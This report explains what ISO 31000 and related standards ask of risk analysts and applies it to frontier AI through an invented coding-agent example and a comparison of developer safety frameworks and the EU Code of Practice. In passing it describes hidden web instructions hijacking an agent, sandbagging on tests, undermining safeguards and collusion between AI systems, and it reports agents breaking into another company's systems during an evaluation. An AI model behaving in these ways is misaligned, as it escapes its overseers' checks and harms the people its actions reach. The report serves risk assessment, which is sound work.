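# Comprehensive risk identification and analysis: what risk standards ask for, and how it applies to frontier AI

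## What risk standards ask an analyst to consider

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which people work out what an activity could lead to, how likely that is and how much it would matter, and then judge whether to accept the risk. Engineers, hospitals, insurers and regulators have long practised it, and standards bodies have written down much of what their methods share. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now assess risks too, mostly under their own policies, which raises the question of how well the existing standards fit these systems.

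The best-known general text is *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners cite as ISO 31000. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. The standard's sixteen pages set out principles, definitions, a process, and two lists of matters that an analyst should consider. They don't list dangers to look for, because ISO's technical committee for risk management wrote them for organisations of any size in any sector.

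### Terms and steps

Most of the terms are everyday words with narrower meanings. A *risk source* is anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. Safety specialists call a risk source a *hazard* when it could cause harm. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. ISO also counts the failure of an expected thing to happen, such as a nightly backup that does not run. A *consequence* is an outcome of an event that affects people or objectives. One event can have several causes and several consequences. A *control* is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as an access restriction or monitoring. ISO notes that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. *Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in numbers or in words.

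Risk assessment has three steps. *Risk identification* means finding, recognising and describing risks. *Risk analysis* means working out the nature of a risk and, where appropriate, its level. *Risk evaluation* means comparing the result with criteria for what is acceptable. In a warehouse, for example, an analyst might identify the risk that forklifts and pedestrians sharing an aisle could collide. The analysis covers how often that might happen, how badly it could injure someone and how much the mirrors and speed limit help. Managers then evaluate the risk by comparing it with the level the company has decided it may take. They may do nothing further, look for ways to reduce the risk, order more analysis, keep the existing controls or reconsider their goals.

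Keeping the steps separate matters because an analyst who is already thinking about acceptability while looking for risks will tend to drop the unlikely ones before anyone has estimated them, and later readers won't know those risks were ever considered. In practice, as ISO acknowledges, the steps are repeated. When analysis reveals a new risk source, identification starts again.

The word "evaluation" can cause confusion in AI, where developers use it for a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that risk standards would class these tests as part of risk analysis. A test result provides evidence about a risk, but judging whether the risk is acceptable also requires criteria that the test does not supply.

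### The other documents, and how binding they are

Several other documents are related to ISO 31000. ISO 31073:2022 defines the shared vocabulary and is free to read. IEC 31010:2019, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes techniques for assessing risk and helps analysts choose among them. ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014 gives people who write safety standards common definitions of harm, hazard and risk. ISO 14971:2019 applies risk management to medical devices. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 applies the approach of ISO 31000 to AI, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose ones.

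None of these documents is law in itself, but they differ in whether they set requirements or make recommendations. In ISO and IEC drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO 31000 is subtitled "Guidelines" and uses "should" throughout its process, so a company that skips one of the factors has departed from advice but has not breached a requirement. ISO 14971 sets requirements, and a manufacturer that claims to conform to it has to meet them. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note in the 2025 memo that a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the two devices could affect the occurrence of hazardous situations. ISO 31000 has nothing so specific; its nearest counterpart is the advice to use the best available information and to enquire further where necessary.

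A standard gains legal weight when a statute, regulator or contract refers to it, but even then it does not replace the law. The British Standards Institution warns in its edition of ISO 31000 that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, a separate instrument for general-purpose AI models, has its own procedure for selecting the risks to assess.

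### Frontier AI and an invented case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Many developers have a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Typically, the developer names a few kinds of catastrophe, such as an attack with biological weapons, defines for each the level of capability at which a model would become dangerous, and commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches that level. Governments and companies recognised the importance of such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with five of the longest-standing frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They found that the frameworks were agile and specific to frontier AI but often left out basics such as the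 definition of risk, while the standards were mature and rigorous but frequently abstract.

Suppose that a developer has trained a frontier model and sells a coding agent built on it to 400 businesses (all figures in this example are invented). A programmer gives the agent a written task, and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs commands to test the change and looks things up on the internet. Each customer chooses which of its repositories (where it keeps its code) the agent may read and change. The agent works in an isolated workspace with an internet connection. Someone at the customer has to approve each change before it enters the main version of the code, and an automatic monitor at the developer flags suspicious commands. The developer wants to sell the agent to many more businesses and has asked an analyst to assess the risks first.

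### Seventeen factors

Clause 6.4.2 of ISO 31000 lists eleven factors to consider in risk identification, and clause 6.4.3 lists six for risk analysis. ISO does not group the factors, and they overlap. Time, for instance, appears in both clauses. They are easier to use when sorted by what the analyst has to find out: where a risk comes from, what could follow from it, how uncertain the estimate is, and how reliable the information is.

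Five of the identification factors mainly concern sources. ISO starts with tangible and intangible sources of risk. A server that holds customers' passwords is tangible, while deadline pressure that leads reviewers to approve changes without reading them is intangible. Another factor is threats and opportunities, such as a criminal who plants instructions on a web page for the agent to read, or the chance to clear a backlog of old security flaws. The opportunity belongs in a risk assessment partly because it tempts customers to give the agent wider access.

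ISO treats vulnerabilities and capabilities as a single factor. A password that someone left in a repository years ago is a vulnerability. ISO uses "capabilities" to mean an organisation's resources and knowledge, such as a security team that can respond at night. In AI, the word usually means what a model can do, so the analyst of the coding agent should record both how skilled the developer's staff are at stopping an intrusion and how skilled the agent would be at carrying one out.

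Changes in the external and internal context matter because they can make an assessment outdated. A new law or method of attack changes the external context, and the developer changes the internal context by replacing the agent's underlying model with a newer one. The last of the five is indicators of emerging risks, such as a steady rise in the number of commands that the monitor flags, even if every flagged command so far has been harmless.

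ISO says that an organisation should identify risks whether or not it controls their sources. The developer of the coding agent does not control the web pages that the agent reads, the free software packages that it installs or the care with which customers review its changes. An analyst who recorded only what the developer could fix would leave out most of the ways the agent might cause damage. The developer can decide later what to do about each source, and may decide to withhold the product from some customers.

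The first factors that concern outcomes are causes and events. If the agent deletes a customer's database, the deletion is the event, and the causes might be an ambiguous instruction and a permission that was too broad. The nature and value of assets and resources determine what is at stake. More is at stake in a repository that processes payments than in one that runs a company's lunch menu. ISO also lists consequences and their impact on objectives, so the analyst considers the orders that the customer could not ship and the revenue it lost because of the deletion. At the analysis stage, the corresponding factor is the nature and magnitude of consequences. The analyst separates lost money from leaked personal data or physical injury, and estimates how much of each there would be.

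Complexity and connectivity, another of the analysis factors, matters a lot in software. All 400 customers use the same model, so a defect in it could reach all of them in the same week, whereas 400 human contractors would make different mistakes. ISO notes that consequences can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects, and it advises analysts to allow for more than one type of outcome. A single leaked password may cost a customer money, expose the data of the customer's own clients and damage trust in the developer. An analyst who records only the financial loss will understate the risk, even if the arithmetic is correct.

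Analysts account for uncertainty by considering the likelihood of both events and consequences, such as the chance that the agent leaks a password and the chance that somebody finds and uses it. ISO lists time-related factors in both clauses. These include the delay between an event and its effects. For example, a flaw that the agent writes into a program today may go unused for a year. The analysis clause adds volatility, meaning how quickly the risk changes. An estimate for this month's version of the agent may be of little use after the next update.

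The effectiveness of existing controls directly affects likelihood. It also interacts with another factor, sensitivity, which is how much the result changes when an input changes. To take invented figures, suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, which gives ten flawed changes. If reviewers catch 90% of them, one a month gets through. If reviewers catch only 60%, four get through, so the estimate quadruples. It is fairly common for an estimate to depend this heavily on a number that nobody at the developer has measured. By reporting the sensitivity, an analyst shows the developer which number to measure next.

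ISO pairs sensitivity with confidence levels, which depend on how reliable the information is. If the 90% comes from a survey in which reviewers rated their own diligence, confidence in the figure of one flaw a month should be low. The identification clause, which applies before anything is estimated, also lists limitations of knowledge and reliability of information as a factor. If no hospital has ever used the agent, the analyst knows little about what it would do in one and should write that down. The last factor is the biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved. A product team may assume that customers follow the setup guide, and if it has a launch date to meet, it has a motive not to check.

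For the analysis stage, ISO expands this into a longer list of influences: differences of opinion, perceptions of risk, the quality of the information, the analysts' assumptions and exclusions, and the limits of their techniques. Analysts should consider these, document them and communicate them to the people who decide. Communicating them matters most in practice, because a manager who reads "one serious flaw a month" will decide differently from one who reads the same figure with a note that it depends on a self-reported catch rate and that two engineers disputed it. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when their consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases.

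The analyst is also asked to consider how the eleven identification factors relate to one another. An old password in a repository may be a modest vulnerability on its own. But if an agent can read the repository, has an open internet connection and encounters a web page with hidden instructions, a stranger can get into the customer's systems. An analyst who considered each factor separately could list all of these elements and still miss the attack they make possible together.

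### What "comprehensive" means

ISO includes "structured and comprehensive" among its principles, saying that such an approach contributes to consistent and comparable results. It does not claim that the approach finds every risk. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe comprehensive identification as including sources, potential events and outcomes, possible impacts, and limits of knowledge, with the standards prescribing elements and procedures for finding risks instead of a fixed set of risks.

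"Comprehensive" therefore describes the breadth of what the analyst considers. It can't mean a complete list of risks, because that would contradict ISO's own instruction to consider the limitations of knowledge. The analyst of the coding agent could work through all the factors conscientiously and still miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. A reader can fairly demand a record of how the analyst dealt with each factor, including those that turned up nothing. A register with 200 entries fails that test if all of them came from one brainstorm among the agent's designers, as does a document that covers four grave dangers in depth if nobody looked for others.

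### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The choice of definition often makes little difference. A factory fire harms workers and disrupts the owner's plans, so an analyst would identify it as a risk under either definition.

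The definitions give different results when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the agent writes a flaw into a free software library that one customer maintains and thousands of other firms use. Intruders exploit the flaw and steal the records of people who have never heard of the agent. Suppose this has a probability of 2% a year, and would cost the developer €200,000 in refunds and engineers' time and cost outsiders €30 million (these figures are also invented). The simplest way to combine probability and loss is to multiply them. If the objectives are revenue and the fulfilment of contracts, the analyst reports a risk of only €4,000 a year. Counting the harm to everyone outside the company adds €600,000 a year.

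The gap also affects how risks are treated. ISO's options for treating a risk include sharing it through contracts or insurance, retaining it by informed decision, and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance would protect the developer's €200,000, but the records would still be stolen. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in 2026 about frontier AI, therefore use the term "risk mitigation" and exclude any option that does not itself reduce harm.

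ISO 31000 lets an organisation take outsiders into account. It doesn't confine objectives to profit, so a developer can adopt public safety as one of its own. It counts anyone a decision affects as a stakeholder, and it advises organisations to consider stakeholders' views when they set their criteria and the consequences for external stakeholders when they evaluate risks. But the standard only recommends these steps, and the organisation chooses whether to follow them. The safety definition, by contrast, includes harm to outsiders whatever the company's objectives are.

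That definition also has gaps. It leaves out opportunities, and some harms fit it badly. Discrimination and loss of privacy are real injuries, but rating their severity is contentious, and Ziosi and colleagues report significant difficulties in translating such harms into the terms of risk management. They take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority for the content. That seems right for frontier AI, since the outcomes that worry people most would fall largely on those who neither built nor bought the system.

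### Criticism and revision

ISO 31000 has had critics since it came into use. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Marja Ylönen argued in 2019 that it lacks a solid foundation and that its language is vague and misleading. Practitioners have raised other complaints. In Paladin Risk's *RIP ISO 31000??*, a consultant reacting to the 2017 draft of the current edition objected that the drafters had cut the content, kept definitions that most people do not understand, and explained what organisations should achieve but not how.

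ISO advises analysts to consider factors such as "indicators of emerging risks" but offers no test of whether they have considered them enough. Two analysts could both cite the clause, one after a month of work and the other after an afternoon, and a reader could not tell from its wording which assessment to prefer.

ISO 31000 is deliberately brief, though. When the draft revision appeared, the trade publication The Auditor reported that it aimed for simple language and moved some of the terminology into a separate vocabulary. IEC 31010 covers techniques separately. A standard that has to serve hospitals, banks and AI developers cannot tell each of them how to run a test, and any such instructions would go out of date at different speeds in each field. This justifies leaving out methods, but it is a weaker defence of the definitions. A general standard ought to get those right because so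 many other documents borrow them, so Aven and Ylönen's objection stands on that point. An analyst can use ISO 31000 as a list of questions, but has to find the methods, thresholds and standard of proof elsewhere.

A third edition is in preparation. The revision began on 11 October 2024, according to the *Risk management* page of DIN, the German standards body. The ballot on the committee draft opened on 7 January 2026 and that stage ended on 1 March, according to the *Risk management* page of ISS, the Serbian standards body. ISO's *Risk management* project page also shows the comment period on the draft as closed.

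Once the technical committee reaches consensus on a committee draft, two votes remain. According to ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026), the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft then goes through a confirmation vote on the same terms. ISO 31000 is not among the draft international standards that ISO sent out in July 2026, the month the bulletin covers. The 2018 edition stays current until ISO publishes its replacement.

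ISO lists an ad hoc group on societal risk management within the committee and a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee for AI, both of which relate to the gaps described above. Neither is evidence that the third edition will define risk differently. Until that edition appears, it is a good idea to name the edition when citing ISO 31000 in an assessment, because both the clause numbers and the factors could change.

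## Deciding which risks to assess

Before looking for risks, the analyst needs to set the boundary of the assessment by writing down what the system consists of, which uses the developer intends and which misuse it can foresee, whom the system could affect, what period the assessment covers and what it leaves out. The analyst won't estimate a risk that falls outside this boundary, however large it is.

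For the coding agent, "the system" could mean the trained model alone, or the model together with its workspace, internet connection, monitor and the customers' approval step. The model alone is easier to test, but the other parts are how hidden instructions reach it and how flawed code gets out. The agent is intended to write and test code for businesses. Foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but can expect, given how people behave. For example, a customer might switch off the approval step before a deadline, or an employee might ask the agent to probe a competitor's server. The agent could affect the customers, their clients and anyone who runs free software that it has changed.

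Twelve months would be a reasonable period of use to assess, since the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. But a flaw that the agent writes in month eleven may cause harm in month twenty, so the assessment should include any harm that results from that use, whenever it occurs.

### A model with no single use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that nuclear power has a clearly defined use, while developers of general-purpose AI have to anticipate risks across a far broader scope. (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.) The model inside a coding agent, for example, can also discuss chemistry or draft messages to voters. An assessment limited to the product's advertised uses will miss those abilities, but trying to cover everything the model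 can do leaves no clear place to stop.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to models and not to the systems built on them. But signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the system architecture, the software into which others may integrate the model and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "model" to include all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Testing only the version that customers see would therefore miss other versions that contribute to the risk.

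The scope also needs to cover internal use and testing separately. A developer's engineers may use the agent for months before the first customer does, often in a less tested version and with access to the company's own systems. In the Code, "use" of a model includes use by its provider, and signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during development. They must do the full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, which may be long after employees have started relying on it.

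Developers' policies differ in how they cover internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, applies to internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. After agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. An analyst of the coding agent should give the developer's own use a separate entry, with its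 own permissions and list of people at risk.

### Starting from a list or searching first

Many frontier developers begin with a short list of severe risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. The Frontier Model Forum says all its members' frameworks include at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

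Developers search for the risks that belong on a list by *threat modelling*, which means mapping how a model could lead to a severe outcome. They can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how AI might help cause it, or start from a capability and project how people might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. The weakness of a fixed list is that the search behind it may have happened before anyone knew what the product would be.

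Measure 2.1 of the Code asks signatories to begin with an open-ended search for systemic risks, then add a fixed list. In EU law, a *systemic risk* is, roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. For the search, a signatory lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types to draw on, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples are much broader than the usual list of frontier AI risks. They include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, discrimination, harm to public mental health, environmental damage, harm to non-human welfare and concentration of power.

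While compiling the list, the signatory considers general evidence such as research and incident databases, information about this model and similar ones (including near misses), and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office or bodies the Office has endorsed. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The Code has a separate list of risk sources.

Appendix 1.2 lists nine characteristics that make up a risk's nature. Three are essential and come from the AI Act, the EU law behind the Code: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model. The other six are contributing characteristics. The risk may grow with capability, grow with the number of users, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people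 to cause disproportionate harm. The signatory uses this analysis to decide which candidates count as systemic.

Whatever the search turns up, the signatory must also assess the four risks that Appendix 1.4 specifies:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
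- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Suppose the coding agent's developer has signed the Code. Its open list might contain leaked personal data, a failed payment system, fewer jobs for junior programmers, and a flaw that spreads through a widely used software library. The library flaw is a good candidate for selection because it could reach thousands of firms through the value chain. An ordinary password leak might not be selected, since much simpler software also leaks passwords. It still belongs in the product's general risk assessment, where it may well be the most frequent problem. The developer also has to assess CBRN risk, which is relevant even to a coding product because the same model can answer questions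 about pathogens.

The Code's procedure is the better of the two for finding risks that nobody has listed, but it sets no minimum number of candidates, so a signatory could search half-heartedly, select none and assess only the four specified risks. The difference between the procedures is also getting smaller. Google DeepMind (2025) said in an update to its framework that its assessments include systematic risk identification.

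### What the screening criteria can exclude

In February, Meta (2025) published four criteria for including an outcome in its framework. The outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. In April, OpenAI drew partly on these criteria and added that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of OpenAI's criteria.

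Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria makes the screen stricter than any single criterion. Suppose, for illustration, that each criterion wrongly rejects 10% of the serious risks that reach it, and that these errors are independent. The screen would then reject about 41% of serious risks. Real errors probably overlap, which would reduce that share, but the cumulative effect is a reason to look at the criteria separately.

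A risk is *plausible* if the developer can identify a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. Without this requirement, an analyst could spend months on speculation. A plausible risk can still be improbable, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that unlikely scenarios can be worth including if they are potentially catastrophic. But the criterion could exclude a danger whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet, such as thousands of coding agents reacting to one another's changes in a way that no designer has traced.

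For loss of control, Meta listed failures of control rather than the eventual harms, because it considered many of those harms impossible to foresee. One such failure is losing the ability to monitor a model during operation. An analyst can study that failure without knowing what harm would follow.

A risk is *measurable* if a test that closely tracks the potential for harm exists or the developer can build one. This matters because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the criterion can exclude the risks that people understand least, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than under real conditions. A model that does this well makes its test results unreliable. OpenAI places sandbagging in a second tier, its Research Categories, together with long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear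 and radiological threats. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified context, which does not imply that nuclear risk is small.

The second tier partly makes up for the exclusion, since OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these areas. However, it promises measurement at each covered deployment only for the tracked areas. Appendix 1.2 of the Code has no "measurable" criterion, and the Code's recitals call for precaution particularly where poor data prevent a complete assessment. The Code's approach is sounder for identification, because difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave a risk out, though it should affect how an analyst studies the risk and how much confidence the result deserves.

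Limiting the assessment to *severe* risks focuses it on the largest harms, but which risks qualify depends heavily on the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A severity threshold can exclude harm that builds up from many smaller losses. If one defect in the coding agent cost each of its 400 customers $5 million, the total would be $2 billion. That is far below the higher threshold, and it exceeds the lower one only if the analyst treats the defect as a single incident rather than as 400 separate breaches.

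A risk is *net new* if the same people could not use existing tools to bring about the same outcome at the same scale and cost. This criterion keeps developers from putting effort into harms that a search engine makes just as easy, but it can also exclude an increase in a familiar harm. Suppose a model enables criminals to carry out 1,100 ransomware attacks a year instead of 1,000. The extra 100 attacks happen because of the model, but an analyst could argue that neither the method nor the scale is new.

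The *instantaneous or irremediable* test covers harms that people feel at once or cannot repair afterwards. In such cases the developer cannot learn from early damage, so it has to prevent the harm. Slow harms can fail this test even if they become very large. For example, if customers' programmers gradually stopped reading the agent's changes, no single day would look like an emergency. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and handles them through other processes. In the Code, speed and irreversibility are only contributing characteristics, so a slow risk can still qualify.

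The treatment of persuasion shows how much depends on the choice of criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that a societal response was needed but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI. The Code then made assessing harmful manipulation mandatory, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes it. OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

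Analysts are supposed to identify risks before estimating them, but they need a rough estimate of a risk to reject it as implausible or insufficiently severe. A sensible compromise is to screen each risk by the worst outcome the analyst can credibly describe and to treat any rejection as provisional.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised version of its framework on 8 April 2026. The revision keeps the four criteria, adds loss of control as a domain and changes the wording of "net new". OpenAI's five criteria date from April 2025. When it published the governance framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's cybersecurity threshold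 to a new model.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

"Net new" risk is a strict form of *marginal risk*, which is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. A different baseline can completely change the estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the gradual escalation of risk over successive releases. Suppose the risk from a certain kind of cyberattack starts at 100 on an invented index, and a developer may release a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over the previous level. If five releases each add exactly 10%, the index rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161. Every release complies with the rule, but total risk has risen by about 61% because the increases compound. A limit of 30% above the original level would have stopped the third release.

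A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Forum warns that it could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. If a rival already offers the same dangerous capability to everyone, withholding one more model may also prevent little harm. Because developers have an incentive to believe this argument, it requires evidence that the rival's model is a real substitute, with similar abilities, price and availability.

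OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not rule one out, because the minimum level of protection still depends on what a less careful company does.

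In 2025 Meta compared an outcome with what people could achieve using "existing tools and resources". A rival's AI model could count as an existing tool, so a danger might no longer be net new once one company had released a model that posed it. Meta's 2026 wording avoids this by comparing the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's definition similarly excludes frontier AI from the comparison and gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year.

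The Code may also have a moving baseline. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the chairs who led the drafting say that systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a risk could drop out of scope once the most advanced models surpass the capability behind it, even if the danger were as great as before. An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting both the risk that the new release adds and the total change in risk since a fixed date.

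### Keeping the list short and the exclusions visible

The Frontier Model Forum makes a reasonable case for a narrow list. Its members have other policies for ordinary risks, and frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the few that could be catastrophic. Sorting risks by severity lets a company match its resources to likelihood and impact. Defining thresholds and testing safeguards takes a lot of work, and a team that did this for fifty risks would probably do it badly for most of them. Meta similarly wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across theoretical risks that its models might never present. The Forum also says that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture influences how people see many others.

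This is a good argument for studying a few risks in depth, but it doesn't justify leaving the others unrecorded. Unless the analyst writes down the reason for an exclusion, a later reader can't tell whether it was made for lack of resources or after careful study. The analyst should also name a signal that would reopen each exclusion. The Forum's report similarly recommends monitoring for emerging risks and applying its criteria to any that turn up. Under the Code, signatories have to keep track of the key decisions in their assessments and show them to the AI Office on request.

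For the coding agent, the record might look like this (all entries and figures are invented):

| Candidate risk | Decision | Reason | Signal for reopening or widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw spreads through a shared software library | Assess in depth | Could harm thousands of outside firms | Not needed |
| The agent misuses the developer's own systems during internal use | Assess in depth | Employees give it wider permissions than customers do | Not needed |
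| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Short assessment for this product | The assessment of the underlying model already covers it | A new model, or a customer connects laboratory equipment |
| The agent damages software that controls medical treatment | Exclude | No hospital is a customer, and the contract forbids this use | A hospital applies, or logs show medical code |
| Reviewers lose the skill to spot flaws | Exclude for six months | Slow effect, and no measure exists yet | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of flaws planted as a test |

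The entry on reviewers shows how such a record can fail. Nobody measures the reviewers' catch rate, so the signal cannot appear until someone pays to test them regularly with planted flaws. If the developer won't fund the tests, the analyst should assess the risk now with whatever evidence is available.

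## Finding the sources of risk

Once the boundary is set, the analyst can look for what might cause harm inside it. Hazards are usually the easiest risk sources to notice, because something about them is harmful in itself. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues gives high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples, and contrasts them with sources that do harm only indirectly, such as poor data or unclear authority to make decisions. For the coding agent, a command that can erase a customer's database is a hazard. Confusion about who approves changes at weekends is also a risk source, though a less obvious one.

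### Kinds of source

The search should cover at least seven kinds of source: the model's capabilities, its propensities, its affordances, data, the people who use the system, the organisation that develops it, and outside conditions. Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers the model itself most thoroughly. Its non-exhaustive list of potential sources has 14 entries for capabilities, 10 for propensities, and 13 for affordances and other sources.

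The Code lists *capabilities* such as offensive hacking, long-term planning, using software tools and recognizing when someone is testing the model. *Propensities* are what a model tends to do, such as making things up, performing unreliably, disregarding legal duties or colluding with other AI systems. *Affordances* are what a model's tools, permissions and surroundings allow it to do. The Code's list of affordances and other sources of risk includes access to computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and how easily someone could steal the model or remove its safeguards.

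The coding agent shows why it helps to distinguish these. The ability to write a command that wipes a disk is a capability, while a tendency to run that command when a test keeps failing is a propensity. The agent's affordances, which the customer largely controls in this case, determine whether the command runs on a disposable workspace or a live payment system.

The Code suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning, meaning material planted to corrupt what the model learns, though Appendix 1.3 does not name training data as a source of risk. Ordinary bad data matters too. If the agent learned from millions of public programs, it also learned the insecure coding habits in them.

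Users can be a source of risk even when they mean well. The Code includes inappropriate use, such as applying a model to work that does not match its capabilities. A programmer who pastes a live password into a task to save time also creates risk.

The developer's organisation gets only partial coverage. Appendix 1.3 includes some of a developer's decisions, such as its release strategy, and lists inadequate infrastructure security, but it leaves out the deadlines, staffing and bonuses that influence such decisions. (The Code deals with risk culture in a separate measure.)

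Outside conditions include the balance between attack and defence, which depends partly on how many people want to misuse the model and how capable they are. The appendix does not mention competition between developers, which is a real gap. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety may be a particularly important source of catastrophic risk. If a rival announced a launch date and the coding agent's developer then cut the monitor's testing from six weeks to two, the rival's announcement would belong in the analysis.

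Annex B of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) focuses more on engineering and the system's setting. A Scribd user's summary of the annex, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management*, lists seven headings: complexity of the environment, lack of transparency, level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle, and technology readiness (how mature the technology is for its intended use). The shorter account by Ziosi and colleagues is consistent with this summary where the two overlap.

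Unlike Appendix 1.3, the life-cycle heading would prompt an analyst to ask what happens when the developer retires an old version of the agent. If nobody cancels that version's access keys, a thief could use them a year later. But none of the seven headings would prompt an analyst to ask about biological weapons or about a model that behaves differently during tests. Using both documents fills these gaps, though the analyst still has to add competition as a source of risk.

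### What a search limited to capabilities leaves out

Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' frameworks cover affordances and the setting in which people use a model less systematically than capabilities and propensities. One practical reason is that developers can test capabilities in-house before release, whereas customers decide many of the affordances afterwards.

Suppose the agent issues a seriously destructive command once in every 25,000 changes and makes 10,000 changes a month (these figures are invented). It then issues an average of 0.4 such commands a month. As long as it works in an isolated workspace, each one wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time. Now suppose customers let it work directly on live systems for a quarter of its changes. The expected number of destructive commands on those systems rises from zero to 0.1 a month, or just over one a year. The model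 is the same, so any test of its capabilities would give the same score as before.

A search for dangerous capabilities also begins with what a model does well, so it can miss harm from the model's mistakes, such as the destructive command in this example.

Capabilities still deserve a large share of the effort. A model that lacks useful knowledge of pathogens can't give much help to someone building a biological weapon, whatever permissions it has, so a capability test can rule out much of the risk from that kind of misuse. Such tests are much less informative about an agent whose potential for harm depends on what people connect it to.

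### Taxonomies and the AI Risk Repository

A risk taxonomy sorts known risks into categories. To identify risks with one, an analyst goes through each category and writes down how it could apply to the system, or why it doesn't. This is quick and draws on other people's experience. Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, gave taxonomies their highest rating, partly because the categories are useful input for other methods.

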